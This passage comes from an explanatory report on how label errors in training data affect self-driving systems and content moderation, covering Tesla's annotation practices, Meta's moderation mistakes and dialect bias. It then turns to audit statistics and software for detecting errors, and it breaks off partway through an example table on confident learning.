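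In the interviews, five former annotators described shifting priorities and constant turnover, which they blamed on monotonous work and generally low pay. Four employees said that managers often started projects in response to news reports or social media posts. One such project followed a video in which light from a passenger's watch blinded a camera and shut FSD down, and another followed news reports that cars had failed to stop at railroad crossings. Fixing known problems is sensible, but a team that works this way tends to label the failures that attract attention. Five employees also said that clips regularly showed cars speeding, and that engineers and others above them treated this as a low priority.

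Some of the labeling was for particular routes. According to two former employees, annotators spent hundreds of hours marking curbs and road markings along the route for a robotaxi event at a film studio in October 2024. Before Tesla launched its robotaxi service in Austin, Texas, in June 2025, the Utah labeling staff doubled to about 300 people in half a year, and most of their work was for the launch. Results from such routes are misleading as a guide to FSD's performance elsewhere, because a car that does well on thoroughly labeled streets may still fail on an ordinary street in another city. The practice is not a fault in itself, since Waymo also maps cities in detail before it operates in them.

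High turnover and shifting priorities make label errors more likely, but Reuters does not identify a specific batch of wrong labels or a crash caused by one. Apart from the reported instructions about signs, the public evidence about Tesla's labels is more about working conditions than specific faults.

### Recalls and investigations since 2025

No company or agency is known to have attributed a driving failure even partly to training labels, training data or a map in a US recall or completed federal investigation from 2025 or 2026. NHTSA's investigation of Tesla's FSD in poor visibility is the most relevant, because the agency asked about training data in July 2026. In its March summary, NHTSA counted nine crashes, one of them fatal. Tesla's records revealed further crashes in similar conditions, and in each of those FSD lost track of a vehicle ahead or never detected it.

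Labels are only one possible explanation. Tesla began to remove radar from its system in mid-2021 and now relies on cameras alone. NHTSA has asked for everything connected with an internal Tesla document titled "Radar Saves Us", which it considers relevant to what the company knew about the limits of cameras. Better labels might help the system detect a vehicle through glare if a faint outline remains in the image and annotators left similar outlines unmarked in the training data, but they can't help if the glare hides the vehicle completely. Investigators could start by asking people to find the vehicle in the crash footage. However, the defect under investigation is that FSD failed to recognize poor visibility and warn the driver, and faulty labels for fog or glare could also contribute to that.

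### How errors pass between suppliers

Crash records contain little about how companies make their labels, so interviews with people in the industry are a useful supplement. Saeeda and colleagues compiled a list of 18 recurring types of annotation error from 19 interviews with 20 experts in Europe. Six concern completeness, five accuracy and seven consistency. Several are weaknesses in the labeling process, such as annotators not knowing what the labels are for, rather than wrong labels.

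Four industry experts then reviewed the list. They considered systematic mislabeling, vague instructions and missing edge cases (rare or unexpected situations) the most damaging. One interviewee gave the example of annotators consistently mislabeling a subset of objects, such as red cars. Another had seen annotators trust automatic labels so much that they approved them without really checking.

A testing expert at a carmaker told Saeeda and colleagues that edge cases are difficult because nobody can write instructions for a situation they have not thought of. Annotators could report unfamiliar cases as they find them, but interviewees said that companies often had no mechanism for this. The lack of a feedback loop was one of the two most frequently mentioned completeness problems. A quality expert at an annotation company said that without a feedback loop, teams repeat their mistakes because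 they cannot adjust their approach during the work. Public driving datasets from Udacity and Lyft also have missing labels, though nobody has tied those to a crash.

Other labelling errors matter because a car needs the exact positions of the objects around it. The same testing expert warned against "optimistic" boxes that make an object look smaller than it is. If a box stops 30 centimetres short of a truck's rear corner, a model trained on many such boxes may leave too little space when it passes a truck. Labels can also be in the wrong place because sensors record the same object at different times. If a camera and a laser scanner record a car a tenth of a second apart, a car travelling at 100 km/h moves 2.8 metres in that time, so a box that fits the laser data perfectly will miss much of the car in the camera image.

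Instructions can change as they pass down the supply chain to the annotators, and errors in the finished labels can pass back up into the model. Each company may use its own tools and quality checks. A perception expert at an annotation company told Saeeda and colleagues about having to add a new property and send annotated batches back for correction. If the companies don't record which version of the rules applied to each batch, labels made under old and new rules can end up in the same dataset. An engineer who later finds that the car misjudges parked trailers, for example, may not be able to tell whether the carmaker's rule was wrong, the supplier changed it or the annotators ignored it.

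In some companies, budget cuts halved the share of labels that people reviewed by hand, and wrong classes got through in the unchecked data. A data scientist at a supplier said that correcting errors caused by tight budgets cost three times as much as labeling properly in the first place. The company that saves money on review may not be the one that pays to correct the errors, or that pays for a crash caused by an uncorrected one.

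The list of 18 types is more useful for deciding what to check than for judging which errors are most dangerous. Saeeda and colleagues compiled it from 64 interview topics, dropping those that came up three times or fewer. This could have excluded a rare error with fatal consequences. The topics that came up less often included skipped video frames and incomplete automatic labels, either of which could leave a pedestrian out of the training data.

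One reviewer, who worked for a lower-tier supplier, suggested adding a matrix of how likely and how severe each type of error is. Engineers routinely use such matrices for mechanical parts, for which they have records of what broke and what happened next. For labels, the public record contains two map errors. One damaged a car, and the other contributed to a woman's injuries.

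## Which failures of content moderation have been traced to labels?

In the clearest case from content moderation, as with the map errors in self-driving cars, software acted directly on a wrong label instead of being trained on it. A social media reviewer's decision that an image breaks the rules is a label, and software can use it to remove every copy of the image.

### A cartoon of the Colombian police

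In September 2020, during protests over a police killing, a Facebook user in Colombia posted a cartoon of the national police crest in which three officers beat someone lying on the ground. Facebook's owner, Meta, removed it 16 months later. A reviewer had mistakenly put the image in a "bank" of material from criminal organizations, according to the Oversight Board's *Colombian police cartoon* (2022). The Board is an outside body that can overturn Meta's moderation decisions on appeal.

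In a comment on the case, the Center for Democracy & Technology (2022), a US digital rights group, described how such a bank probably works. A program converts the banked image into a hash, a string of characters that serves as a fingerprint, then hashes other images on the site and looks for matches. Adding a watermark or rotating the image barely changes this kind of hash, so slightly altered copies still match. The program can't distinguish an image posted to praise violence from one posted to condemn it.

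Meta told the Board that two reviewers must agree before an image enters a bank of this kind. The Board does not explain how the cartoon got past this check. A second reviewer catches a mistake only if they don't make the same one, and both reviewers could have misread a cartoon that shows a police crest and uniformed men beating someone.

Other reviewers at Meta recognized the mistake in 210 of the 215 appeals (98%) from people whose copies were removed. Each successful appeal restored one post but left the image in the bank, where it could match the next copy. The user whose case reached the Board was apparently one of the five who lost. In that user's appeal, Meta dropped its original reason for the removal and decided that the cartoon incited violence, which was also wrong.

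Meta had a system meant to catch such errors, and the successful appeals triggered an alert to its engineers at about the time Meta removed the user's post. A month later, nobody had reviewed the image, and the Board could not establish whether the engineers had told the team responsible for reviewing it. Meta took the cartoon out of the bank only after the Board selected the case. It then restored the remaining posts and cancelled the penalties on users' accounts.

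Meta itself named the wrong entry as the cause, and the posts would have had nothing to match without it, so no retraining experiment is needed to support the link. The Board did not blame unclear rules, which points to a reviewer's error rather than faulty instructions. The scale of the harm is less clear. The user's post had only three views when Meta removed it. Meta counted all the removals but barred the Board from publishing the total, saying it would not accurately reflect the quality of the system.

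Some matching failures don't start with a label. The Center for Democracy & Technology also cites more than 413,000 items that Meta had to restore in early 2022. Meta attributed those removals to a software bug.

Unlike a matching bank, which repeats one label exactly, a classifier is a model that generalizes from many labels to score posts it has never seen. One stray error has little effect on a classifier, but if reviewers often make the same mistake, the classifier can learn it and apply it to new posts. Engineers then have to find and correct the wrong labels and retrain the model, rather than delete one entry as they could in a matching bank.

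Meta's *Oversight Board Selects a Case Regarding a Comment with a Cartoon*, last updated in June 2023, describes the company's repairs. Meta expected more of its teams to adopt an "appeals circuit breaker", which pauses action on an image after a small number of successful appeals so that people can review it again. A working circuit breaker would have paused action on the cartoon well before its 210th successful appeal. For some established banks, teams already pulled out heavily appealed items within 48 hours for possible review. Meta was also testing a "hygiene sweep" that looks for patterns in appeals.

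The Board had also asked Meta to publish how often its banks contain wrong entries, broken down by policy. Meta refused, arguing that figures for one component would mislead people because a later step may correct the error. In this case, the later step corrected individual posts but left the cause in place. Outsiders have no figures to check whether the repairs worked, apart from any that transparency laws require.

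### Palestinian Arabic in May 2021

The evidence about classifiers is weaker. When violence broke out in Israel and the Palestinian territories in May 2021, Palestinians complained that Meta was removing legitimate posts. On the Oversight Board's recommendation, Meta hired the consultancy BSR (Business for Social Responsibility) to examine whether Meta had moderated Arabic and Hebrew posts without bias. In *Human Rights Due Diligence of Meta's Impacts in Israel and Palestine in May 2021* (2022), BSR reported that Meta had wrongly removed posts in both languages and left up incitement against both Israelis and Palestinians.

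Meta wrongly removed more Arabic content than Hebrew content per user. It had a classifier for hostile speech in Arabic but no working one in Hebrew, and it had lost Hebrew-speaking moderators in the weeks before the crisis, so more Hebrew posts that broke the rules stayed up.

BSR concluded that Meta's Arabic classifiers were probably less accurate for Palestinian Arabic than for other dialects, partly because their training data "likely reproduces the errors of human reviewers". The classifiers learn from reviewers' decisions, which serve as labels, and Meta may not have sent posts in Palestinian Arabic to reviewers who understood the dialect. A reviewer who misreads a local expression could remove a harmless post, and the classifier could then learn to flag that expression in other posts.

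This link is therefore inferred. BSR published no error rates by dialect and did not report having speakers of Palestinian Arabic recheck the training labels. Elsewhere, it lists the classifiers' errors only as a possible cause for Meta to investigate. It also notes that Palestinian Arabic is less common than other dialects, so a classifier might do worse on it even if every label were right.

Other causes could explain much of the difference between the languages. Meta's rules against praising terrorist organizations, which it bases partly on US law, affect Palestinians more because Hamas governs Gaza and takes part in politics. The number of posts to review rose as much as tenfold on peak days, and Meta did not have enough reviewers who knew Arabic or Hebrew. Nobody had data on how often posts in each language broke the rules. Meta could isolate the effect of the labels by having Palestinian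 Arabic speakers correct them and then retraining the classifier, but no such test is known to be public.

BSR did document one labeling mistake from the same crisis. An outsourced worker was updating Meta's list of blocked hashtags, using US Treasury data that included the Al Aqsa Brigade, an armed group. The worker added #AlAqsa, which people were widely using for the Al-Aqsa Mosque in Jerusalem, one of the holiest sites in Islam. Meta then hid the hashtag from search results, days after Israeli police had entered the mosque. As with the police cartoon, this is a documented link only in a loose sense, because software applied one person's entry directly.

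BSR also reported that Meta recorded how severe a hateful post was but not which group it attacked, which amounts to a schema fault. As a result, Meta could not tell whether antisemitic posts had increased during the crisis. Organizations that track antisemitism reported posts that Meta had missed, although BSR could not verify their figures. This omission can hide a failure that affects one group, though it doesn't necessarily make moderation worse.

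Meta has never accepted BSR's findings. *Israel and Palestine Due Diligence Exercise* (Meta, 2022), its response, states that publishing the document was not an admission of the findings or an agreement with them. But the company had already launched a Hebrew classifier and begun experimenting with software that identifies Arabic dialects. Contractors could no longer add blocked keywords without approval from an internal team. In ARTICLE 19's *Israel and Palestine* (2024), an open letter to Meta, civil society groups called the company's progress insufficient.

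Meta (2025) reported in its final update on the BSR recommendations, published in December 2025, that it had launched a system in November 2024 to send Arabic posts to the moderators most likely to understand their dialect. The company expects this to reduce errors, but the update gives no error rates from before or after the change. Better routing should also improve future training labels, but classifiers trained on the old labels will still reflect them until engineers retrain those classifiers. Meta does not mention relabeling older posts. It also decided to take no further action on tracking which groups hateful posts attack, citing limited resources.

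### African American English

Researchers have better evidence about labels in datasets they can inspect. In *The Risk of Racial Bias in Hate Speech Detection*, Sap, Card and colleagues (2019) asked whether annotators and classifiers treat African American English as more offensive than other English. Many Black Americans and some other people speak this dialect. It includes words that outsiders may take as insults, such as a reclaimed slur used as a friendly greeting.

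The researchers examined two widely used collections of tweets, both with crowdsourced labels. One has about 25,000 tweets labeled as hate speech, offensive or neither, with at least three annotators for each tweet. The other has about 100,000 tweets labeled as hateful, abusive, spam or none of these, with five annotators for each. The researchers used a program to estimate each tweet's dialect from its words. In both datasets, tweets that more closely resembled African American English were more likely to have a label such as "offensive" or "abusive", with correlations of 0.42 and 0.35.

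Sap and colleagues then trained a classifier on each dataset. Among tweets that annotators had not labeled offensive, the first classifier labeled 46.3% of those in African American English "offensive", compared with 9.0% of those in White-aligned English, the English more typical of White users. The second wrongly labeled 26.0% of African American English tweets "abusive", compared with 4.5% of White-aligned tweets. It also wrongly cleared 30.5% of the White-aligned tweets that should have had another label, compared with 4.2% of such tweets in African American English.

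Accuracy alone would not have revealed the problem, because the first classifier correctly classified 94.3% of the African American English tweets and 87.5% of the others. Annotators had labeled 77% of that dataset offensive, and probably a larger share of the African American English tweets, so a classifier could score well on those tweets by calling nearly all of them offensive. The true rate of false alarms may be higher than 46.3%, because the test labels came from the same annotation process.

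The bias also appeared in new data. On tweets from people who had reported their own race, the first classifier was 1.5 times as likely to label a Black author's tweet offensive as a White author's. This shows bias only if both groups' tweets are equally offensive on average, which the researchers assumed.

Sap and colleagues ran an experiment on Mechanical Turk with 1,351 tweets to test whether the annotators' instructions mattered. Some workers saw only the tweet. Others also saw its likely dialect or the author's likely race, along with a note that certain words are usually less toxic when members of a minority use them. The table gives their answers for tweets in African American English.

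| What workers saw | "Yes, this could offend someone" | "Yes, this offends me" |
|---|---|---|
| The tweet alone | 42.5% | 26.9% |
| The tweet and its likely dialect | 33.1% | 23.2% |
| The tweet and the author's likely race | 30.1% | 18.0% |

Both kinds of context significantly reduced the share of tweets that workers thought could offend someone, but only information about race significantly changed whether the workers themselves were offended. So at least some of the "offensive" labels depended on what the workers knew as well as on the tweet.

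The experiment doesn't show that the new labels were right. About three quarters of the workers were White, and some may have changed their answers to avoid seeming prejudiced. The instructions also told them that some of the words were harmless, so they may have just followed that hint. The survey *Handling Bias in Toxic Speech Detection* (2022) warns that telling annotators about an author's race can sometimes strengthen their prejudices. Sap and colleagues also did not train a classifier on the new labels, so they did not test whether better instructions would reduce its false alarms.

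The way researchers chose the tweets may be another cause. The smaller dataset started from a list of terms associated with hate speech, which would bring in many tweets containing reclaimed slurs. Sap and colleagues repeated their analysis leaving out one word at a time and found that no single word explained most of the correlations. But the link between the dialect and the "hateful" label in the larger dataset nearly vanished without two forms of one reclaimed slur.

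### Tools in actual use

Sap and colleagues trained their classifiers as experiments, so those results show a labeling fault but no known failure. They also tested Perspective, a comment-scoring tool made by Jigsaw, which is owned by Google's parent company. Jigsaw had trained it on labels from crowdworkers who saw only the text. Perspective gave "I saw him yesterday" a toxicity score of 6% and gave 95% to a version with a mild vulgarity common in African American English.

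Differences were much smaller in two large collections of ordinary tweets, where the correlation between Perspective's scores and African American English or Black authorship was about 0.06 and 0.04. It was 0.31 and 0.45 in the two labeled datasets, which contain far more abuse and strong language. The link between Perspective's training labels and these differences is at most inferred, because nobody outside the company could correct the labels and retrain the tool.

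Commercial tools still made similar mistakes years later. In *Lost in Moderation*, Hartmann, Oueslati and colleagues (2025) sent five million queries to moderation services from OpenAI, Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Jigsaw. The services often treated words for groups, such as "black", as signs of hate. They flagged too many reclaimed slurs and posts arguing against hate, but missed hateful posts that avoided obvious slurs. OpenAI's and Amazon's services did slightly better than the others.

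Those errors can occur even when annotators label every post correctly. If most of the training posts that contain the word "black" are abusive, a model can learn to associate the word with abuse. Hartmann and colleagues could send text to the services and see the scores, but they had no access to the training data, so they could not tell whether the errors came from wrong labels or from the mix of posts.

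*Harm Is Behavioural, Moderation Is Lexical* (Sabadin, Harding and Kingston, 2026) tested whether five open systems, including two recent ones designed for many languages, could tell hateful messages from similar-looking harmless ones in 11 languages. The systems did worse than individual native speakers in 51 of the 55 combinations of system and language. The more capable systems did better in nine languages but stayed close to chance in Arabic and in Hindi written in Latin letters. The study did not include Meta's own classifiers, and two of its three authors work for a vendor, Tuteliq. Still, the Arabic result makes it less likely that the problems BSR described come only from Meta's reviewers.

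### When is disagreement a mistake?

When two annotators disagree about a tweet, one of them may have made a mistake, or they may understand the tweet differently. A company can reduce mistakes with training, clearer rules or a majority vote, but these methods can also hide real differences of view.

The best evidence that disagreement is mostly error comes from *Multilingual HateCheck* (2022), a set of tests for hate speech detectors in 10 languages. Native-speaking experts wrote and labeled the test messages, and other annotators then labeled them under explicit rules. In most languages, there were few messages (less than 5%) on which at least two in three annotators disagreed with the experts. The experts reviewed these messages and found that the annotators had nearly always failed to apply the rules. But the experts had written the messages to have clear answers, and they were judging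 disagreements with their own labels.

People disagree much more about real posts. *Majority Vote Silences Minority Values* (2026) found disagreement on 48.7% of the 15,383 training posts in HateXplain, a dataset of social media posts. In 405 of the 950 disputed test posts, annotators were split only between "hate speech" and "offensive". This could reflect different personal thresholds, as the paper argues, but instructions that distinguish the two labels poorly would produce the same pattern. The distinction matters a great deal to a platform that removes hate speech but allows merely offensive posts.

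Even annotators who belong to the group concerned can disagree about how to label a post. In *IYKYK (But AI Doesn't)*, Chance, Pattichis and colleagues (2026) recruited 21 annotators to study three slurs that some Black people, LGBTQIA+ people and women have reclaimed. For each slur, annotators from the relevant community labeled 100 posts. Their agreement, on a scale similar to kappa, was only between 0.06 and 0.21. It rose only slightly when they assumed that the post's author belonged to their community. Perspective's scores matched their judgments poorly.

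The annotators had no training and often little context, so some may have guessed who was speaking to whom. But in interviews, they also connected their answers to their own experiences with the words. The study had few annotators, most of them recruited through groups for AI researchers, so it can't establish what whole communities think. Still, it shows that hiring annotators from the right community may not produce agreement.

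Munir and colleagues recommend that developers keep such disagreement as information. They also report that annotators in insecure jobs often give the answer they think the customer wants because they fear losing pay. High agreement may therefore hide differences of opinion.

A method that preserves every annotator's perspective would also preserve views that deserve no weight in a moderation system. *Annotators with Attitudes* (2021), a follow-up by Sap and others, found that annotators who held more racist beliefs were more likely to rate posts in African American English as racist. The annotators' own race made no difference to these ratings. Recording the disagreement is still useful, but someone has to decide which differences should affect the final label.

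It helps to ask annotators why they disagreed. If an annotator changes their answer after rereading the rule, the first answer was probably a mistake. If one annotator explains a phrase that the others misunderstood, the minority label may be right. An annotator may also understand both the post and the rule but think the rule is wrong.

Facebook's deletions of Arabic posts show the difference between misapplying a rule and having a bad one. Magdy, Mubarak and Salminen (2025), in *Who Should Set the Standards?*, collected 448 posts that Facebook had deleted, most of them about the Israeli–Palestinian conflict, and had 10 Arab annotators judge each one. In about 60% of the judgments, the annotator thought the post broke none of Facebook's rules, and in 71%, the annotator thought it should have stayed up. So in at least 11% of the judgments, an annotator thought a post broke a rule but should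 have stayed up anyway.

These figures don't measure Facebook's error rate, because users chose which deleted posts to submit and all the annotators were Arab. Israeli annotators might have judged some posts differently. Magdy and colleagues also mention Facebook's ban, since relaxed, on posts with the Arabic word *shahid*, or "martyr". A reviewer who removed a harmless post because of that ban would have labeled it correctly under the rule, and a classifier that learned the rule perfectly could still have removed posts by people mourning a relative.

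A rule for settling ties can affect a label as much as the annotators' views do. *Exploring Boundaries and Intensities in Offensive and Hate Speech* (2024) describes about 8,300 tweets in Amharic, a major language of Ethiopia, where armed conflict has made online hate especially dangerous. Five native speakers labeled each tweet, and all five agreed on only 39% of them. When two labels had two votes each, the researchers gave priority to "hate". A tweet with two votes for "hate", two for "normal" and one for "offensive" would therefore be labeled "hate", although three of the five annotators had chosen a different label.

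This may be a sensible precaution if missed incitement could get someone killed. But it always moves doubtful tweets in the same direction, so a model can learn it like any other systematic tendency in the labels. Platforms have also failed in the opposite direction. Sabadin and colleagues cite a 2023 Amnesty International report that Meta failed to deal adequately with posts targeting Tigrayans during the war in northern Ethiopia. No one is known to have traced that failure to wrong labels, and a shortage of labels could be as much of a problem. People interviewed for *Think Outside the Data* (2025) said technology companies had always underfunded annotation in languages from "less profitable regions".

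Labels for posts about a conflict also vary when software assigns them. *A Social Media Analysis of Discourse on the Israel--Palestine Conflict on Telegram* (2026) compared three automated methods of labeling 87,617 messages as pro-Palestinian, pro-Israeli or neutral. Any two methods gave different labels to roughly 40% of the messages, usually because only one of them labeled the message neutral. The labels concern political stance, not hate speech, and the comparison didn't involve human annotators' opinions. But a team that used one of these methods to label its training data would get different labels for about four in 10 messages if it switched to another.

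## How much do human audits of datasets catch?

Before releasing a model, a company can audit the dataset for bad labels by having people check all the labels, or a sample of them, against the data. How many bad labels they catch depends on which items they check and whether they recognize the mistakes.

### What a random sample can show

In a basic audit, the auditor draws items at random and has someone relabel them without seeing the existing labels, because people tend to confirm an answer they are shown. Where the old and new labels differ, a senior expert decides which is right. The share of old labels found to be wrong is an estimate of the dataset's error rate.

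An auditor who checks 300 random labels and finds no errors can say with 95% confidence that the error rate is below about 1%. If 1% of all the labels were wrong, the chance of drawing 300 correct ones would be 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 4.9%, and a higher error rate would make it smaller. As a rule of thumb, a sample of n labels with no errors puts the rate below about 3/n. This assumes that the auditor recognizes every wrong label. If the auditor notices only half of them, the bound for 300 labels rises to about 2%.

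Most audits find some errors, but small samples give only rough estimates of the error rate. In *On Efficient and Statistical Quality Estimation for Data Annotation*, Klie, Haladjian and colleagues (2024) calculated the margin of error for a batch of 1,000 labels of which 5% are wrong. A sample of 100 has a margin of about four percentage points either way, so if the estimate is 5%, the true rate could be anywhere from about 1% to 9%. A sample of 200 still has a margin of 2.75 points.

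A customer may only need to decide whether to accept a batch of labels, and for this Klie and colleagues borrow acceptance sampling from manufacturing. In one of their plans, an inspector checks 428 labels from a batch of 1,000 and rejects the batch if more than eight are wrong. Under this plan, the inspector accepts at least 99% of batches in which 1% of labels are wrong, and at most 10% of batches in which 3% are wrong.

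Inspectors can save work by checking labels one at a time and stopping once the result is clear. In a test on CoNLL-2003, a well-known text dataset with errors in 6.4% of its sentences, this method needed an average of about 92 sentences to reach a decision, which was almost always to reject the dataset. Estimating the error rate with the desired precision would have taken at least 803 sentences.

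For image datasets, they recommend sampling whole images instead of single boxes, because the calculations assume that errors are independent and a hurried annotator may make several mistakes in one image. This also lets the auditor notice people who have no box, which a sample of boxes cannot include.

### Rare and dangerous errors

A random audit can miss errors concentrated in a rare class. Suppose a driving dataset contains a million labeled boxes, 2,000 of which show wheelchair users, and annotators gave 20% of those 2,000 the wrong class. These 400 errors make up 0.04% of all boxes, so a random sample of 300 boxes contains 0.12 of them on average. If all other labels are correct, the auditor will probably find no errors and correctly report that fewer than 1% of labels are wrong, without detecting the 20% error rate for wheelchair users.

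| What the auditor checks | Expected errors of this kind | Chance of finding at least one |
|---|---|---|
| 300 random boxes | 0.12 | 11% |
| 7,500 random boxes | 3 | 95% |
| 14 random boxes that show wheelchair users | 2.8 | 96% |
| 300 random boxes that show wheelchair users | 60 | Almost 100% |

Sampling by rare class takes much less work than enlarging the random sample, but the auditor first has to find the wheelchair users. If annotators labeled 400 of them "cyclist", a search for the label "wheelchair user" returns only the 1,600 correct boxes, and the audit finds nothing wrong. To catch these errors, the auditor also has to search the classes that annotators could have confused with wheelchair users, or choose images without relying on the labels, for example by sampling footage recorded outside hospitals.

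Auditors can also sample according to how much harm an error could do. A missing label on a person just ahead of the car matters more than a loose box around a parked van, so a carmaker might check more of the people within braking distance and tolerate fewer errors among them. The matrix of likelihood and severity that a reviewer suggested to Saeeda and colleagues could help auditors decide where to look. But strict limits require many checks. To show with 95% confidence that fewer than 0.1% of these labels are wrong, an auditor would have to check about 3,000 and find no errors.

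A sample that favors risky items overstates the overall error rate unless the auditor corrects for it. If 300 boxes of wheelchair users contain 60 errors and 300 other boxes contain 3, the combined error rate is 10.5%. After weighting each group by its share of the dataset, the rate is about 1%.

The same problem arises when a model chooses what to audit. In *Generalizable Error Modeling for Search Relevance Data Annotation Tasks*, Peters, Hashemi and Rae (2023), all at Apple, used a model to predict which search-result ratings from an industrial annotation program were wrong. The model used clues such as an annotator's past mistakes and the time spent on a task. For music searches, auditing the riskiest ratings first caught 80% of the errors in about 3,000 checks, compared with about 5,000 for random sampling. The researchers warn that error rates calculated from a sample chosen this way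 will be much too high.

### The Udacity hand check

Roboflow (2020), a company that sells computer vision tools, manually checked all 15,000 images in a driving dataset from the online school Udacity. It found problems in 4,986 (33%). Thousands of vehicles, hundreds of pedestrians and dozens of cyclists had no label. Some bounding boxes were far too large, duplicated or drawn around nothing. At least 217 images had no labels even though they showed cars, trucks, pedestrians or "street lights", by which Roboflow probably meant traffic lights.

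According to VentureBeat, the crowdsourcing company Autti labeled the images with both software and people. Udacity responded that it had released the dataset only for education and had never suggested that the labels were complete. It said its own car ran only on a closed test track and had not been on public streets for several years. Nobody has linked a crash to the data.

By the time of the check, developers had made 1,800 copies of the dataset on the code-sharing site GitHub, and Roboflow reported that thousands of students were using it to build an open-source self-driving car. A much smaller audit would probably have revealed the problem, because 10 random images had a 98% chance of including at least one with a fault. Other users may well have noticed faults without reporting them. Harvey and colleagues cite earlier research in which practitioners regularly found label errors in public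 datasets but generally did not document or publish them.

The 33% is the share of images with errors, so the share of wrong labels could be much lower. The corrected dataset has about 6.5 labels per image. If errors occurred independently, an error rate of about 6% per label would affect a third of the images. Roboflow also counted a duplicated box the same as a missing pedestrian. The company had a commercial interest in drawing attention to bad data.

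Roboflow's *Udacity Self Driving Car Dataset* (2020) describes the labels in its corrected version as "hand-checked for accuracy" but discloses that many duplicated boxes remain, especially around traffic lights. The company said it planned to train models on both the original and corrected versions, which would help show how much the missing labels matter.

### Planted test questions

A company can check annotators while they work by planting test questions, also called gold questions. These are items with known answers hidden among the ordinary ones.

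In *A Benchmark Dataset of Check-worthy Factual Claims* (2020), participants decided whether sentences contained a factual claim worth checking. Three experts first agreed on labels for 1,032 sentences. About one in 10 of the sentences each participant saw came from this set, without the participant knowing. A program chose a sentence type first and then a sentence of that type, which can make rare types appear more often than in a simple random draw. Participants gained points for matching the experts and lost points for mistakes, losing more for more serious ones.

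Companies can also pay annotators according to their results. *Incentivizing High-Quality Human Annotations with Golden Questions* (2025) cites a 2011 study in which such rewards improved accuracy, but notes that annotators can collude to beat the test. Collusion is easier when there are few questions. *The Challenge of Variable Effort Crowdsourcing and How Visible Gold Can Help* (2021) warns that questions from a small pool come up repeatedly and workers flag them.

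Even an honest annotator can pass the test and still make a dangerous mistake. Someone who labels every wheelchair user as a cyclist can get a perfect score if none of the planted images shows a wheelchair. Two people told Harvey and colleagues that, for this reason, test items need to be representative. Teams should also score each class separately, which is how a Google Health team caught the annotator who had missed nearly all the diseased scans. Test items that experts readily agree on may be easier than the rest of the data.

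### Second opinions and shared mistakes

A majority vote corrects a mistake only when most of the annotators don't make it. Suppose three annotators each mistake wheelchair users for cyclists in 20% of pictures. If their mistakes are independent, a majority vote is wrong in 10.4% of pictures. The annotators also disagree on 48% of the pictures, so the company can tell that something is wrong.

Now suppose that all three make the mistake in the same pictures, perhaps because the instructions show wheelchairs only from the side and these pictures show them from behind. The vote is still wrong 20% of the time, but the three always agree. An auditor trained on the same instructions might make the same mistake. Finding it requires better evidence, such as earlier video frames that show the wheelchair more clearly. Similarly, the audit of ChestX-ray14 found faults by comparing the labels with the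 X-rays instead of the reports.

There is little research on how much repeated labeling and adjudication improve labels. *Analyzing Dataset Annotation Quality Management in the Wild* (Klie, Eckart de Castilho and Gurevych, 2023) found that only a few studies had thoroughly tested the effects of common quality checks. Some of these studies suggest that giving more weight to reliable annotators can produce better labels than a simple majority vote, though a majority vote is often hard to beat.

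The effect of having a second person review annotations is better documented, at least for surgical images. In the study by Rädsch and colleagues, the annotation companies' reviewers did little to improve typical quality and left most of the severe errors in place. Review was more likely to help when instruments were dark, overlapping or partly hidden, so companies could get more from reviewers by sending them those images first.

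A second check can also be too lenient. TACRED is a text dataset whose labels describe relationships, such as that between a person and their employer. Its makers inspected 300 labels and estimated that 6.7% were wrong, but other researchers later rechecked the whole dataset and put the figure at 23.9%. Sample size can't explain this gap, although Klie and colleagues present it as a reason to use larger samples. If 23.9% of the labels were wrong, a random sample of 300 would contain about 72 errors, and the makers found only about 20. The two groups probably had different standards for what counts as an error. If so, checking 3,000 labels by the makers' standard would have produced a similar estimate.

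### What annotation teams actually do

Careful audits appear to be uncommon in published research. Klie and colleagues examined 591 papers that introduced text datasets, and about half reported that people had labeled, written or checked the data. Of that half, 52% reported agreement between annotators, 18% estimated an error rate and 9% used planted questions. The samples checked to estimate error rates had a median size of 200, and no paper gave a statistical reason for its sample size. Klie and colleagues recommend at least 500. Only one person read and graded the papers. They all came from leading venues, so ordinary practice may be worse.

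*Who Annotates in NLP?* (Kunilovskaya, Bhatia et al., 2026) used a language model to extract details of 2,667 annotation tasks from 1,603 language-processing papers published between 2018 and 2025. Researchers described how they recruited annotators for 90.4% of the tasks, but described training for only 18.7% and released the guidelines for 34.1%. They gave less detail when annotators judged a model's output than when annotators built a dataset, although such judgments often support a paper's main claims.

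Checks are also poorly reported for hate speech data. *Web(er) of Hate* (2025) surveyed datasets and found no clear account of quality control for about half of them (69). Twelve used tests for annotators, and 10 had outside experts check a subset of the labels.

Researchers may have checked labels without reporting it. Eight of the 10 people Harvey and colleagues interviewed had looked through some of the labels to see if they passed the "sniff test", but such checks are often informal and unrecorded. Few had asked an annotator to label the same item again later, which can help separate careless slips from real differences of opinion. One interviewee said, "I don't know that that's ever been done." A study that Harvey and colleagues cite found that only 56 of more than 80,000 language-processing papers report having annotators relabel their own items.

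To fix wrong labels, a team also has to know what caused them, not just how many there are. Besides annotator errors and unclear instructions, Harvey and colleagues list three other causes: the item may not contain the answer, the answer may depend on personal values, or the annotator may be the wrong person for the task. If a picture is too dark to make out, for example, the team has to reprocess or discard it. But Harvey and colleagues cite research in which managers treated widespread disagreement as carelessness and refused to pay large numbers of annotators.

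The surveys cover published research, mostly on text, so they reveal little about private audits at carmakers and medical companies. The interviews by Saeeda and colleagues partly cover the car industry. One expert said there was so much data that manual review was "not economically viable". Another described annotation companies that aimed for 95% accuracy and relied on manual review to reach it. That target allows 50,000 errors in a dataset of a million boxes, so a company could meet it even after mislabeling all 2,000 wheelchair users in the dataset.

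## How well does software find wrong labels?

A manual audit covers a few hundred or a few thousand labels, so a company with a million labels needs to know which to check first. Label error detection software ranks labels by how likely they are to be wrong, usually so that people can recheck those at the top. Precision is the share of flagged labels that are wrong, and recall is the share of all wrong labels that the software flags. Low precision wastes reviewers' time, but low recall is more dangerous because people may assume that unflagged labels are correct.

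### Confident learning, step by step

*Confident Learning* (Northcutt, Jiang and Chuang, 2019) describes the best-known method, which works with any model that gives a probability for each class. Engineers first need a prediction for each item from a model that was not trained on it, because a network can memorise a wrong label and then predict it. They might split the dataset into five parts, train on four, predict labels for the fifth, and repeat until every item has a prediction.

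Suppose this produces the following predictions for eight street images.

| Image | Label | Probability of "pedestrian" | Probability of "cyclist" | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | Pedestrian | 0.95 | 0.05 | Agrees |
| B | Pedestrian | 0.90 | 0.10 | Agrees |
| C | Pedestrian | 0.85 | 0.15 | Agrees |
| D | Pedestrian | 0.10 | 0.90 | Flagged |
| E | Cyclist | 0.20 | 0.80 | Agrees |
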